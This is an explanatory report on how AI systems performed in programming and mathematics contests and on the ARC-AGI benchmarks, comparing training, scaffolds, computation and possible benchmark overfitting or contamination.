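The company also simulated contests from Codeforces, a website that rates competitive programmers much as chess federations rate players. These results separate the parts of the preparation:

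| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public examples | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

Preparation raised o1's rating by 541 points. More than half of that gain came from the simplest step, discarding programs that failed the examples printed with the problem. The elaborate part of the strategy added 122 points. o3 rated 510 points higher than the full o1-ioi system, which under the usual rating formula means it would finish ahead in about 95% of contests.

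OpenAI's o3 reached gold level on these problems without the hand-designed strategy. The company did not report a run of o3 with the strategy, so it is unknown how much it would have added. o3 also had more reinforcement learning and newer training data than o1-ioi. The 183-point gap between their IOI scores therefore reflects the model's improvement minus whatever the strategy added to o1-ioi's score.

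o3 also had some contest preparation. OpenAI used other Codeforces problems to track its progress during training. Its Codeforces rating also depended on a learned scoring function, which helped choose up to ten submissions per problem from 1,162 attempts. "General-purpose" here means that OpenAI had not built a scaffold around the IOI's rules, not that the model had little practice at contest programming.

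Two studies from the chip company NVIDIA suggest that a contest strategy can still help a great deal. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a method much like o1-ioi's to bring gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, to gold level on the 2025 IOI problems. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of training and strategy separately. They collected 22,000 contest problems, had a stronger model write solutions, and trained two NVIDIA models on those solutions. They also trained the smaller model, Nano, with reinforcement learning.

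Their strategy, GenCorrect, runs for five rounds. In each one the model writes up to 200 programs, the software submits ten that differ from one another, and the model sees the resulting subtask scores before the next round. On the 2025 IOI problems, where gold required 438.3 points, the average scores were:

| | Nano | Ultra, a much larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one attempt per problem | 130 | 273 |
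| After contest training, one attempt | 291 | 304 |
| With GenCorrect and 50 submissions | 468 | 502 |

Contest training more than doubled the small model's score but raised the large model's by only 31 points, though the large model also received much less of this training. GenCorrect, a submission strategy, added more to the large model's score than to the small one's. A good submission strategy can evidently still help a better model, at least when the model starts well short of full marks.

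### OpenAI and Google in 2025

A year after o1-ioi, OpenAI entered the 2025 IOI through an online track for AI, with the students' time limit and 50 submissions per problem. Its system scored at gold level and would have placed sixth among the 330 human contestants. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*, the company had not trained a model for the contest this time. It used several general-purpose models together, the best of which had just won gold in mathematics.

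OpenAI and Google took part in the ICPC World Finals in Baku that September. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, one more than the best of the 139 university teams. Willison quotes Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI, who said that the company "did not train any model specifically for the ICPC" and used no specially built harness. GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. GPT-5 solved eleven problems on the first submission, and the experimental model solved the last one on the ninth try. Willison later added that the system could run code but had no internet access.

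Google's entry, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, solved ten problems and would have placed second. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, report that it started ten minutes late and solved eight problems within 45 minutes. It also solved one problem that no university team solved. That problem concerned liquid flowing through a network of ducts, each of which can be open, closed or partly open, so there are infinitely many possible settings. The system gave each reservoir a priority, calculated the best duct settings for those priorities, and then searched for the priorities that restricted the flow most. A standard theorem guarantees that this method leads to the answer.

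Google was more explicit about its training. Lin and Cheng write that the model's reinforcement learning included some of the hardest problems programmers have faced. For each contest problem, several copies of the model proposed programs, ran tests and revised their work based on all the attempts. The system also built on Google's mathematics entry, which had itself been prepared for the olympiad.

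The two companies' statements differ less than they seem to. OpenAI said it did no training specifically for the ICPC, but that doesn't rule out extensive training on similar problems. Google described training on such problems but didn't call it specific to the ICPC.

The conditions also make the scores hard to compare. In a Codeforces discussion started by jonathanirvings, one commenter quotes a statement that OpenAI's team "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment". Google's entry reportedly competed under conditions closer to those of the human teams. The ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were correct, but did not check the system that produced them.

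### Beating the best human contestants in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI sponsored an exhibition match at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a Japanese contest for the world's best competitive programmers. Its system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human finalist scored 4,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* describes the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness to increase test-time compute. The system had usually finished earlier contests within an hour, but it needed about three hours for the fourth problem and longer for the fifth, which no human solved. The result is better evidence of the system's ability than a quick perfect score would be, because the problems were hard enough to test its limits.

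NVIDIA's team then ran its larger model during the August 2026 IOI, before the problems were public. The model scored 535.4 points. The best student, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, as People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) confirms. Ficek and colleagues kept to the contest's limits on time, submissions and internet access, but the IOI did not supervise the run. The run used up to 760 of NVIDIA's own high-end GPUs, and the researchers warn against treating the result as a comparison on equal resources.

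To prepare for this IOI, they used the previous year's problems to choose a better source of training solutions, compressed the model so that it could write programs 3.7 times as fast, and expanded the last round to 1,000 candidates. After the contest they ran their standard five-round strategy five times on the new problems. It averaged 521.7, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. The special final round may therefore have added about 14 points, or nothing, because the live score falls within that range. The standard strategy would probably have beaten the top student too, though not on every run. All these runs used a model that NVIDIA had trained heavily on contest problems, so they test only the last stage of preparation.

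Released models can now solve some extremely hard contest problems. 网易's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026) describes a test on a five-day-old Codeforces problem that only one of 519 contestants had solved. GPT-6.2 Astra produced a program in under 13 minutes and Gemini 4 Neon in under 16. Claude Opus 5.5, which had no tools on its first run, stopped after writing a command to test its idea by brute force. The testers checked the programs against small cases on their own computer but did not submit them to the official judge, and one problem is far too few to rank the models.

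*How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, at medium reasoning effort and with one attempt per problem, scored below the average contestant on all but one of the IOI tasks tested. The exceptional results all came from systems that used much more computation, more submissions or both.

### From contest problems to software projects

A contest problem specifies exactly what a program must do, and the contestant starts from an empty file. A programmer on a real project usually has to find the right place to make a change in a large existing codebase, work out what an imprecise request means, and avoid breaking anything else. Success at one kind of work does not guarantee success at the other.

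OpenAI tested the same series of models on both. SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 faults from real software projects, provides the comparison with repositories:

| Change of model | Gain in Codeforces rating | Gain on SWE-bench Verified, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1-preview | 450 | 8.1 |
| o1-preview to o1 | 415 | 8.6 |
| o1 to o3 | 1,051 | 22.8 |

At every step, each additional 100 points of contest rating came with about two more percentage points on real faults. This regularity is good evidence that whatever improved the models also helped outside contests. It is weaker evidence that contest practice caused the improvement in software work, because each new model had more training of several kinds, and practice on software tasks could have raised the scores on real faults by itself. Leaked answers may also have contributed, given what OpenAI later found when it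 examined this benchmark.

The pattern did not hold on a second test, HackerRank Astra, which has 65 tasks modelled on building features for web applications. Each task involves several files and has no public examples to check against. o1-preview beat GPT-4o by 10 percentage points, but o1 beat o1-preview by only 3, or about two tasks, even though it had reached the 89th percentile on Codeforces, up from o1-preview's 62nd. The sample is small, but a model can evidently improve a lot at contests and only a little at more practical work.

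*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* does not report how o1-ioi did on either test, although those results would have shown most directly whether special contest preparation helps or harms ordinary programming. NVIDIA's results have a similar gap, because Ficek and colleagues did not test the effect of Nano's contest training on software projects. The training tripled Nano's success rate on the 2025 ICPC problems, from 16.9% to 51.0%, so the benefit extended to contests with different rules, but they caution that their findings may not generalise beyond competitive programming.

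## The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize

XTX Markets launched the $10 million AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize in November 2023. The fund includes a $5 million grand prize for gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and smaller progress prizes for earlier contests. To claim the grand prize, a winner must share its model publicly. NVIDIA researchers won one round by training on solutions that a stronger model had written, and a year later the company used the same method to train models for programming contests. Contestants build on models that anyone can download, which makes it easier to judge how much of a score comes from their own work rather than the original model.

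### Three rounds

According to XTX Markets' *Updates*, the prize's advisers include the Fields Medallists Timothy Gowers and Terence Tao, as well as Kevin Buzzard and Leonardo de Moura, who helped found the earlier IMO Grand Challenge. The progress prizes run on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Contestants submit programs, and Kaggle runs them on new problems that the contestants cannot see.

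*AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) describes the conditions of the second round. The organisers published ten of the 110 problems as examples, used 50 for a public leaderboard during the contest and kept 50 for the final ranking. Each program received the problems one at a time and had five hours, no internet access and four L4 GPUs, which are modest chips by data-centre standards. Each team could submit one program a day.

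Every answer is a whole number, so a computer can mark it. If a geometry problem's answer is a length of 7/3, for example, the problem might ask for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which is 10. A model gets full credit for the right number even if it guessed a pattern or tried many cases by computer, whereas at the olympiad itself it would also need a proof.

| Round | Teams | Best score out of 50 | First prize |
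|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2024 | 1,161 | 29 (Numina) | $131,072 |
| Second, 2025 | Over 2,200 | 34 (NVIDIA) | $262,144 |
| Third, 2026 | Over 4,000 | 46 (top of the leaderboard in April) | About $270,000 |

These scores understate the progress, because the problems became harder. The first round was about as hard as the exams American students take to qualify for their national olympiad, according to AIhub's *CMU Math team's innovative approach secures 2nd place at the AIMO Prize* (2024). The second was at the level of national olympiads, and the third went up to IMO level. But the hardware also improved, and third-round programs could use an H100, a much more powerful chip than the L4.

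The third round also offered about $1.59 million for a score of 47. Nobody reached that score, according to *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify*, a talk by one of the contestants (Nakago, 2026).

### How Numina and NVIDIA won

Numina, a group that develops open AI for mathematics, started from DeepSeekMath-Base, a model with seven billion parameters that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on a great deal of mathematics. Numina collected more than 800,000 competition problems with solutions. It called this collection a key factor in its success, according to XTX Markets' *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024). It also taught the model to write short Python programs while solving a problem, run them and continue from the results. In the contest, the system made 48 attempts at each problem and chose the most common answer.

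NVIDIA's seven-person team started from Qwen2.5-14B-Base, a general model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team took problems from an online forum for competition mathematics and used DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, to write solutions to them. It then trained the Qwen model on 2.2 million of these solutions.

Code was harder to add, because DeepSeek-R1 would not write programs partway through a solution when asked. The team found another model that would, but many of its programs only repeated simple calculations. It therefore filtered for solutions in which the code did something important, such as an exhaustive search, and trained on the 15,000 that remained. Finally, it averaged the settings of the models from before and after the code training, with weights of 30% and 70%. On 256 problems from other contests, each version voted among 16 attempts:

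| Version | Correct answers | Average length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before code training | 62.9% | 11,203 |
| After code training | 66.8% | 15,834 |
| Average of the two | 69.1% | 12,489 |

Speed mattered almost as much as accuracy. The system generated text about 2.6 times as fast by using lower numerical precision and a small helper model that predicted the next few tokens. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* explains that the system might make 12 attempts at a problem but stop once four gave the same answer. It used the time saved on easy problems for later ones.

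The contest did not always reward the better mathematical model. Towards the end, NVIDIA's team had a new model that did much better on the team's own tests, but they could not get a high score with it. One possible reason is that its solutions were about 10% longer than the old model's, which left less time for hard problems.

We can estimate the value of NVIDIA's training by comparing its model with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model of the same size that DeepSeek had also trained on R1's solutions. On single attempts, NVIDIA's model scored 73.7% to DeepSeek's 65.8% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and 57.9% to 48.4% on the 2025 exam. NVIDIA's training therefore added roughly eight to ten percentage points over the model already available. Much of the rest of its model's performance came from R1, which DeepSeek released while the second round was under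 way.

### The third round and an off-the-shelf model

In August 2025, between the second and third rounds, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model that anyone can download. OpenAI reported that it scored 97.9% on the 2025 AIME with tools, compared with 98.4% for the company's commercial model o3. NVIDIA's winning model scored 73.3% on the same exam, even when its answer was chosen by a vote among 64 attempts. This large improvement came within a few months and without any contribution from the contestants.

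*Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025), a post on a Lean users' forum, noted a leaderboard score of 38 out of 50 on 1 December.

The best evidence on what contestants added comes from one who tried hard to improve on the new model, gpt-oss-120b, and failed. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) reports that the model, with no extra training, averaged 39.3 out of 50 over 21 runs on the third-round leaderboard. It could run Python and made eight attempts at each problem, and a vote that gave confident attempts more weight decided the final answer.

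Nitarach then tested more than 20 changes, such as telling the model to start with small cases or to work backwards, but none reliably helped. When told to write code first, the model scored 41 on one run, then 38 and 34 on the next two. Replacing it with the smaller gpt-oss-20b lowered the average from 39.3 to 31.0, a far bigger effect than most of the changes to the instructions. On OpenAI's chart, the smaller model had scored slightly higher than the larger one on the 2025 AIME, so that exam had become too easy to show the difference between them.

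The baseline included some contestants' work, since Nitarach built on a system that another entrant had shared. Nitarach estimates that the model solved about 69% of problems on a single attempt, which would be 34 or 35 out of 50 without voting. Voting would then account for about five points. With a single attempt at each problem, the new model would still have roughly matched NVIDIA's winning score, on harder problems.

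Nitarach's explanation of why varied instructions didn't help is less convincing. They should be most useful when attempts with the same instructions tend to fail together. The paper argues that this was not happening, because its estimates of the correlation between attempts were all negative. But for any problem with both right and wrong attempts, the formula it uses simplifies to

−1 / (N − 1),

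where N is the number of attempts. With eight attempts the result is −0.143 whatever the model did. The scores are still good evidence that the changes failed, but the correlations cannot explain why.

Choosing among answers left more room for improvement. The organisers found that with 20 attempts per problem, gpt-oss-120b produced the correct answer at least once for about 45.5 of the 50 problems in the final set (95% interval 43 to 48). With 100 attempts, it did so for about 49. The difficulty was recognising the correct answer. If a model gives it 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, adding votes from further attempts makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

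In the second round, NVIDIA trained a model to compare several solutions and pick the best, but this took too long to use in its entry. In the third round, some contestants had the model combine earlier attempts into better ones, or let several copies of it share the results of the code they ran.

### Luck at the top of the leaderboard

According to Nakago, most entrants to the third round made many attempts at each problem and chose an answer by vote. The public accounts by Nitarach and Nakago do not describe the winner's method in detail, but Nakago attributes the win to a high-variance approach, one whose scores changed a lot from run to run. The team rankings also changed considerably between the leaderboard and the final result.

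Programs whose scores vary widely from run to run have an advantage when thousands of teams compete for a few prizes. Nitarach's unmodified system scored from 34 to 42, with about a 5.6% chance of reaching 42 on any one run. A team that ran it 42 times would have about a 91% chance of scoring 42 at least once (1 − 0.944⁴²). In Nakago's simulation, about four of 200 teams with a high-variance program would reach 45, while a program with a higher average and steadier scores almost never would.

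Time limits probably caused much of the variation. The problems arrived in random order, and a program had to decide how long to spend on each without seeing the rest. Nakago suggests showing all the problems at the start. The variation makes the gap between 39 and 46 a poor measure of contestants' skill, since part of the gap comes from one team being the luckiest of several thousand.

Contestants could still improve the model by further training, but this was much harder than in earlier rounds. Nakago's team at the company Sakana AI found it easy to improve models of around 20 billion parameters but very difficult to improve those above 100 billion, because the existing collections of problems were too weak. Numina and NVIDIA had won largely through better training data, but by 2026 OpenAI had already done most of that work for all contestants.

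High scores also don't show whether a model could solve a slightly different version of the same problem. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, are turning problems from the prize and other contests into templates in which the numbers can change, such as the side lengths of a triangle. They report that some variants systematically mislead leading models, including GPT-5.2. In their competition, researchers use a model's internal workings to predict whether it will still answer correctly after such changes. The better of their two baseline methods was right about 69% of the time in a small trial, compared with 50% for guessing.

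### Commercial models and open ones

In September 2025 the organisers published a comparison of commercial and open models on the second round's problems. Nitarach recounts that commercial models, given enough computation, solved all 50 problems in a March 2025 evaluation with OpenAI. The best Kaggle entry solved 34. The comparison's title said the gap between commercial and open models was shrinking, but these two scores do not measure that gap well, because the Kaggle entry had to finish in five hours on four small chips.

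The gap is wide in research mathematics. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) reported the results of its third test, on ten research problems. A system built around OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nine, and Astra alone solved seven for $36. The only entrant based on an open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, solved none and cost about $2,000. Reviewers judged it generally less capable than the leading model of December 2025. One entrant cannot represent every open model, but the result suggests that open models still trail in research mathematics despite catching up on contest answers.

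Judging by the prize's rules and the companies' business, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have had little reason to compete. They sell access to their best models, and the grand prize requires the winner to share its model publicly. Even the progress prizes require a model that can run offline on Kaggle's hardware. The $5 million would hardly make up for giving away a leading model, when OpenAI reportedly spent millions on the Navier–Stokes problem alone. OpenAI and Google could also get the prestige of olympiad gold without releasing a model, as they did in 2025.

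NVIDIA sells chips, and open models that run well on them help its business. It gave its winnings to its charitable foundation. Igor Gitman, a member of the winning team, said that NVIDIA would have been working on mathematical reasoning even without the contest, but that the contest let the team test its models on someone else's problems. NVIDIA also used data and techniques from the winning entry to train its Llama Nemotron Ultra model.

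### An open gold medal and a new contest

In July 2026 an open system reached the gold-medal standard that the grand prize was created to encourage. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA entered a system based on its Nemotron 3 Ultra model in that year's olympiad. Official graders gave it 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for gold. It solved four problems completely and earned one point on each of the other two. NVIDIA released the trained models, their additional training data and the code.

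The system wrote 384 proofs for each problem in its first round. Two versions of the model then each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments gave it full marks. If none passed, the models revised the best ones in up to seven further rounds. The checking was good, but it overestimated the final submission's score, at about 32 points, because it gave too much credit to the proofs of problems 3 and 6. A separate panel of AI judges also overrated those proofs.

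This took far more computation than a Kaggle entry could use. The run used about 4,800 GPU-hours for six problems, or 800 per problem. A third-round entry had one GPU for five hours to solve 50 problems, or six minutes each. NVIDIA used about 8,000 times as many GPU-hours per problem, on newer chips.

The organisers do not appear to have awarded the grand prize as of early December 2026. A gold medal for a publicly released system seems to meet the prize's main condition, but they would have to decide whether NVIDIA's entry satisfies the detailed rules.

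The newest contest, which the AIMO Prize (2026) announced in June, addresses some weaknesses of the earlier rounds. It has six IMO-style problems, and experts grade full proofs, so guessing the right answer is no longer enough. Contestants may start only from the OLMo, SmolLM or Apertus families of models, whose developers publish their training data as well as the finished models. That rules out gpt-oss-120b, so contestants' own work should account for more of the result. But this rule alone would not stop them from training on solutions written by a stronger model, as NVIDIA did in 2025.

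## The ARC Prize

The AI researcher François Chollet designed a set of puzzles that, unlike olympiads and programming contests, were meant not to reward practice. They grew into a series of three benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3, and since 2024 the ARC Prize has offered money for beating them. By December 2026 the best model had scored nearly full marks on ARC-AGI-2 and, with a favourable set-up, full marks on ARC-AGI-3. Practice probably helped, though the organisers cannot tell how much.

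### What the puzzles test

In 2019 Chollet proposed judging a system's intelligence by how efficiently it learns new skills. Performance at one skill is a poor guide, since a program can be superhuman at Go and unable to learn anything else. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve problems it was neither designed nor trained for.

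Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten possible colours. Every puzzle has its own rule, and solving it takes only knowledge that young children have, such as what an object is or how to count a few things.

The puzzle below is invented and smaller than most real ones. People see coloured squares, but a language model usually receives numbers. Here 0 is the background, 3 is green and 6 is magenta.

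```
Example 1     3 0 0 0   →   0 0 0 3
              0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0

Example 2     3 0 0 6   →   0 0 3 6
              3 0 0 0       0 0 0 3

Test          0 3 0 0   →   ?
              3 0 6 0
```

Both examples fit the rule that green squares slide right until they meet the edge or another square, so the top row of the test becomes 0 0 0 3. Mirroring could also explain the first example but not the second, because the mirror image of 3 0 0 6 is 6 0 0 3.

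The bottom row is ambiguous. The answer is 0 3 6 0 if magenta squares stay where they are, and 0 0 3 6 if they slide too. The examples don't show which is right, because their only magenta square is already at the edge. Some real puzzles are ambiguous in the same way, which is one reason solvers get two attempts.

The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the original set, ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025, has the same format but takes people about five minutes per puzzle. Its puzzles may combine several rules, or apply a rule differently in different parts of the grid.

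The organisers tested ARC-AGI-2 on more than 400 members of the public and kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved. They therefore give the human score as 100%. But the average tester scored 60%, according to ARC Prize (2025), so a system could match a typical person with a score well below 100%.

### How the prize works

The first contest on these puzzles, in 2020, had a $20,000 prize fund. Its winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that tried many combinations of hand-written operations. Chollet and Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize in 2024 with more than $1 million, and that year's winning team scored 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

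Like the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, the contest runs on Kaggle. Programs have no internet access, which rules out commercial models such as GPT and Claude. In 2025 each submission could use about $50 of computation. Teams must publish their code under a permissive licence before receiving their official scores. The 2025 grand prize of $700,000 required a score of 85% within these limits.

ARC-AGI-2 has four sets of puzzles:

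| Set | Puzzles | Who may have seen them | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 1,000 | Anyone | Training a system |
| Public evaluation | 120 | Anyone | Testing one's own system |
| Semi-private | 120 | Companies whose models have taken the test | Leaderboards |
| Private | 120 | Nobody outside the organisation | Final ranking |

Commercial models have a separate leaderboard. To test one, the organisers usually have to send the puzzles to the developer's servers, so they use the semi-private set and accept some risk of a leak. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each score against its cost. The organisers began insisting on cost figures after they tested OpenAI's o3, which could score higher by using more computation.

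### Two versions of o3

Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI invited the organisers to test a preview of o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles with six attempts at each, and 87.5% with 1,024.

The organisers now estimate that the first result cost $26 per puzzle and the second $4,560, or $456,000 for all 100 puzzles. These estimates are rough because OpenAI never sold this version. In March 2025 the organisers had estimated $200 per puzzle for the first result. Even the lowest estimate is far more than the $5 or so they would have paid a person.

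Chollet called the result a breakthrough and argued that no amount of computation would have brought GPT-4 to such a score. He suspected that o3 searched through many possible lines of reasoning and used some kind of evaluator to choose among them. He noted that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles, and he did not consider it AGI.

OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the tested version of o3 on 75% of the public training set. This was within the rules, since the set exists for training. But the organisers had not tested a version without this training, so they could not tell how much it had contributed to the score.

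The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 did much worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on the same semi-private set at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles before failing or running out of time. It got 82% of those right, but the organisers left this result off the leaderboard because the puzzles that a model finishes first tend to be easier.

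OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 differed from the preview in several ways. It was a different model that could process images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. It also had less test-time compute. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC puzzles, though its training data probably included some from the web. Because several things changed at once, the gap of 23 to 35 points between the released model and the preview's cheaper setting cannot show how much any one change, including the lack of direct ARC training, affected the score.

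The o3 preview's lead over the released version almost disappeared on ARC-AGI-2. The organisers estimated that the preview's cheaper setting would score about 4% on the new puzzles, and the released o3 scored 1.9% at low effort and 2.9% at medium. Much of the preview's advantage may have been specific to the older puzzles, but this evidence is weak because the new ones may have been too hard to reveal a difference between the versions.

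A similar gap appeared on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard, original mathematics problems. OpenAI announced a score of over 25% for o3 in December 2024, but Epoch AI measured about 10% for the released model. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes one possible reason, that one test used a set of 180 problems and the other a set of 290. Differences in computation probably mattered too. OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the company had many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. The lower score does not show that OpenAI broke the agreement, since less computation or different problems could also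 have produced it.

### ARC-AGI-2 and refinement loops

Nobody came close to the grand prize in 2025. The winning team, NVARC from NVIDIA, scored 24.0% on the private puzzles, ahead of 1,454 other teams. By the end of the year, commercial models scored much higher, but at a higher price. The table combines results from ARC Prize (2025) with the calculated cost of each correct answer.

| System | Score | Cost per puzzle | Cost per correct answer |
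|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC, the contest winner | 24.0% | $0.20 | $0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | $2.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | $5.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's scaffold | 54% | $30 | $56 |

NVARC used a model with four billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. The team trained it on many computer-generated puzzles, then used test-time training, which means training the model further on each new puzzle's examples before it answers. AlphaProof did something similar at the 2024 olympiad, training on variations of a hard problem. Opus 4.5 scored about one and a half times as high as NVARC's system but cost eleven times as much per puzzle.

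Poetiq's scaffold uses what the organisers call a refinement loop, which repeatedly improves a candidate solution in response to feedback. The invented puzzle shows how such a loop can work:

1. The model proposes a rule as a short program, such as "reverse each row".
2. The scaffold runs the program on the examples. It gets the first one right, but in the second it turns 3 0 0 6 into 6 0 0 3 instead of 0 0 3 6.
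3. The model sees the mistake and writes a new program, in which green squares slide right until something blocks them.
4. This program gets both examples right, so the scaffold runs it on the test grid.

The examples make this possible because a computer can check a rule against them without knowing the answer to the test. A wrong rule can still pass. Here, a program that moves only green squares and one that moves every square would both fit the examples but give different answers on the test. The scaffold that got a released model to olympiad gold was also a refinement loop, but it relied on the model to check its own proofs.

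Contestants have built several kinds of loop. Jeremy Berman's system evolves rules written in English, while Eric Pang's evolves Python programs and saves useful pieces for later puzzles. The organisers also count test-time training as a loop, which gradually refines the model's internal settings instead of a written rule. Commercial reasoning models do something comparable within a single answer when they check a guess and try another. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Deep Think used 138,000.

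Poetiq's loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points at about 37 times the cost. Poetiq reported that the same method brought Opus 4.5 to a similar level at about $60 per puzzle. The method therefore worked with more than one company's model, but it relied on puzzles that include a way to check answers. Chollet and colleagues describe the scaffolds they had seen by then as domain-specific.

### How a model can practise for unfamiliar puzzles

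Chollet had tried to prevent models from memorising answers by making every puzzle different and keeping the test sets private. But a developer that can make enough similar puzzles does not need the private ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could work. A model writes new puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles. The private puzzles would still be new to the model, but they would probably resemble some it had practised on.

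The organisers call this a new kind of overfitting, which depends on how much a model already knows about the type of task. They believe it has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Their main evidence comes from a test in which Gemini 3 Deep Think received only grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or of colours. Its reasoning still named the colours that ARC assigns to 3 and 6: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid."

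This shows that the model had learned from ARC material and recognised the format, but it is much weaker evidence that practice raised the score. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, along with software that displays them in colour, so a model could learn the colour code from ordinary web pages. The organisers say they don't know how much this overfitting helps, or whether developers did it deliberately. Deliberate work is at least plausible, since ARC Prize (2024) had heard from several large companies that had started internal projects on the benchmark.

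The design of ARC-AGI-2 may have made the problem worse. The organisers matched the difficulty of the public, semi-private and private evaluation sets so that scores would be comparable, but this also made the public puzzles good practice for the private ones. *ARC-AGI-3* recommends that future designers make private tests clearly different from anything they publish.

Small models better show how far practice on the format can go. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won the 2025 prize for best paper, has only seven million parameters and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. In 2026 another small model, with 76 million parameters and no earlier training, scored 35.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 contest's public leaderboard, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Opus 4.5 had scored close to that a year earlier. But Opus 4.5 could also write software and discuss history, which nobody would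 expect of a network this small, so a model can score 36% without much general ability.

The organisers still consider the rising scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 a sign of real progress. Language models that answer without reasoning at length still scored poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, when many of the puzzles had been public for over six years. If exposure to the puzzles were enough to raise scores, those models should have improved too. The reasoning models that did well on the puzzles also became useful for programming, though developers may simply have trained them for both.

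ARC-AGI-2 can no longer distinguish the leading models. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. Less than two years earlier, every language model tested without extended reasoning had scored zero.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press one of five keys, click on a cell or undo the last move, though not every game allows all of these. The player has to work out what the keys do and how to win by experimenting, without instructions. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help.

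Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The organisers set up their own studio to make the games and tried to keep them unlike existing ones. They also compared the games with one another, and treated two as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

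The organisers score each level by comparing the number of actions a system takes with a baseline from people playing the game for the first time. If the baseline is 20 actions, a system that finishes in 20 gets full credit, and one that needs 60 gets less. A score of 100% means completing every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. The scoring penalises a system that tries everything until something works. But it counts only moves in the game, so long computation between moves doesn't lower the score.

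People could solve all the games, but every leading model scored below 1% at launch. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored below 1% when the organisers analysed 160 of their games. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on the semi-private games.

OpenAI was puzzled that a model that had solved open problems in mathematics scored so low. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the software around the model. One of the two settings lets the model keep its earlier reasoning between moves. The other, called compaction, condenses a long record so that the model can continue. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level under the official set-up.

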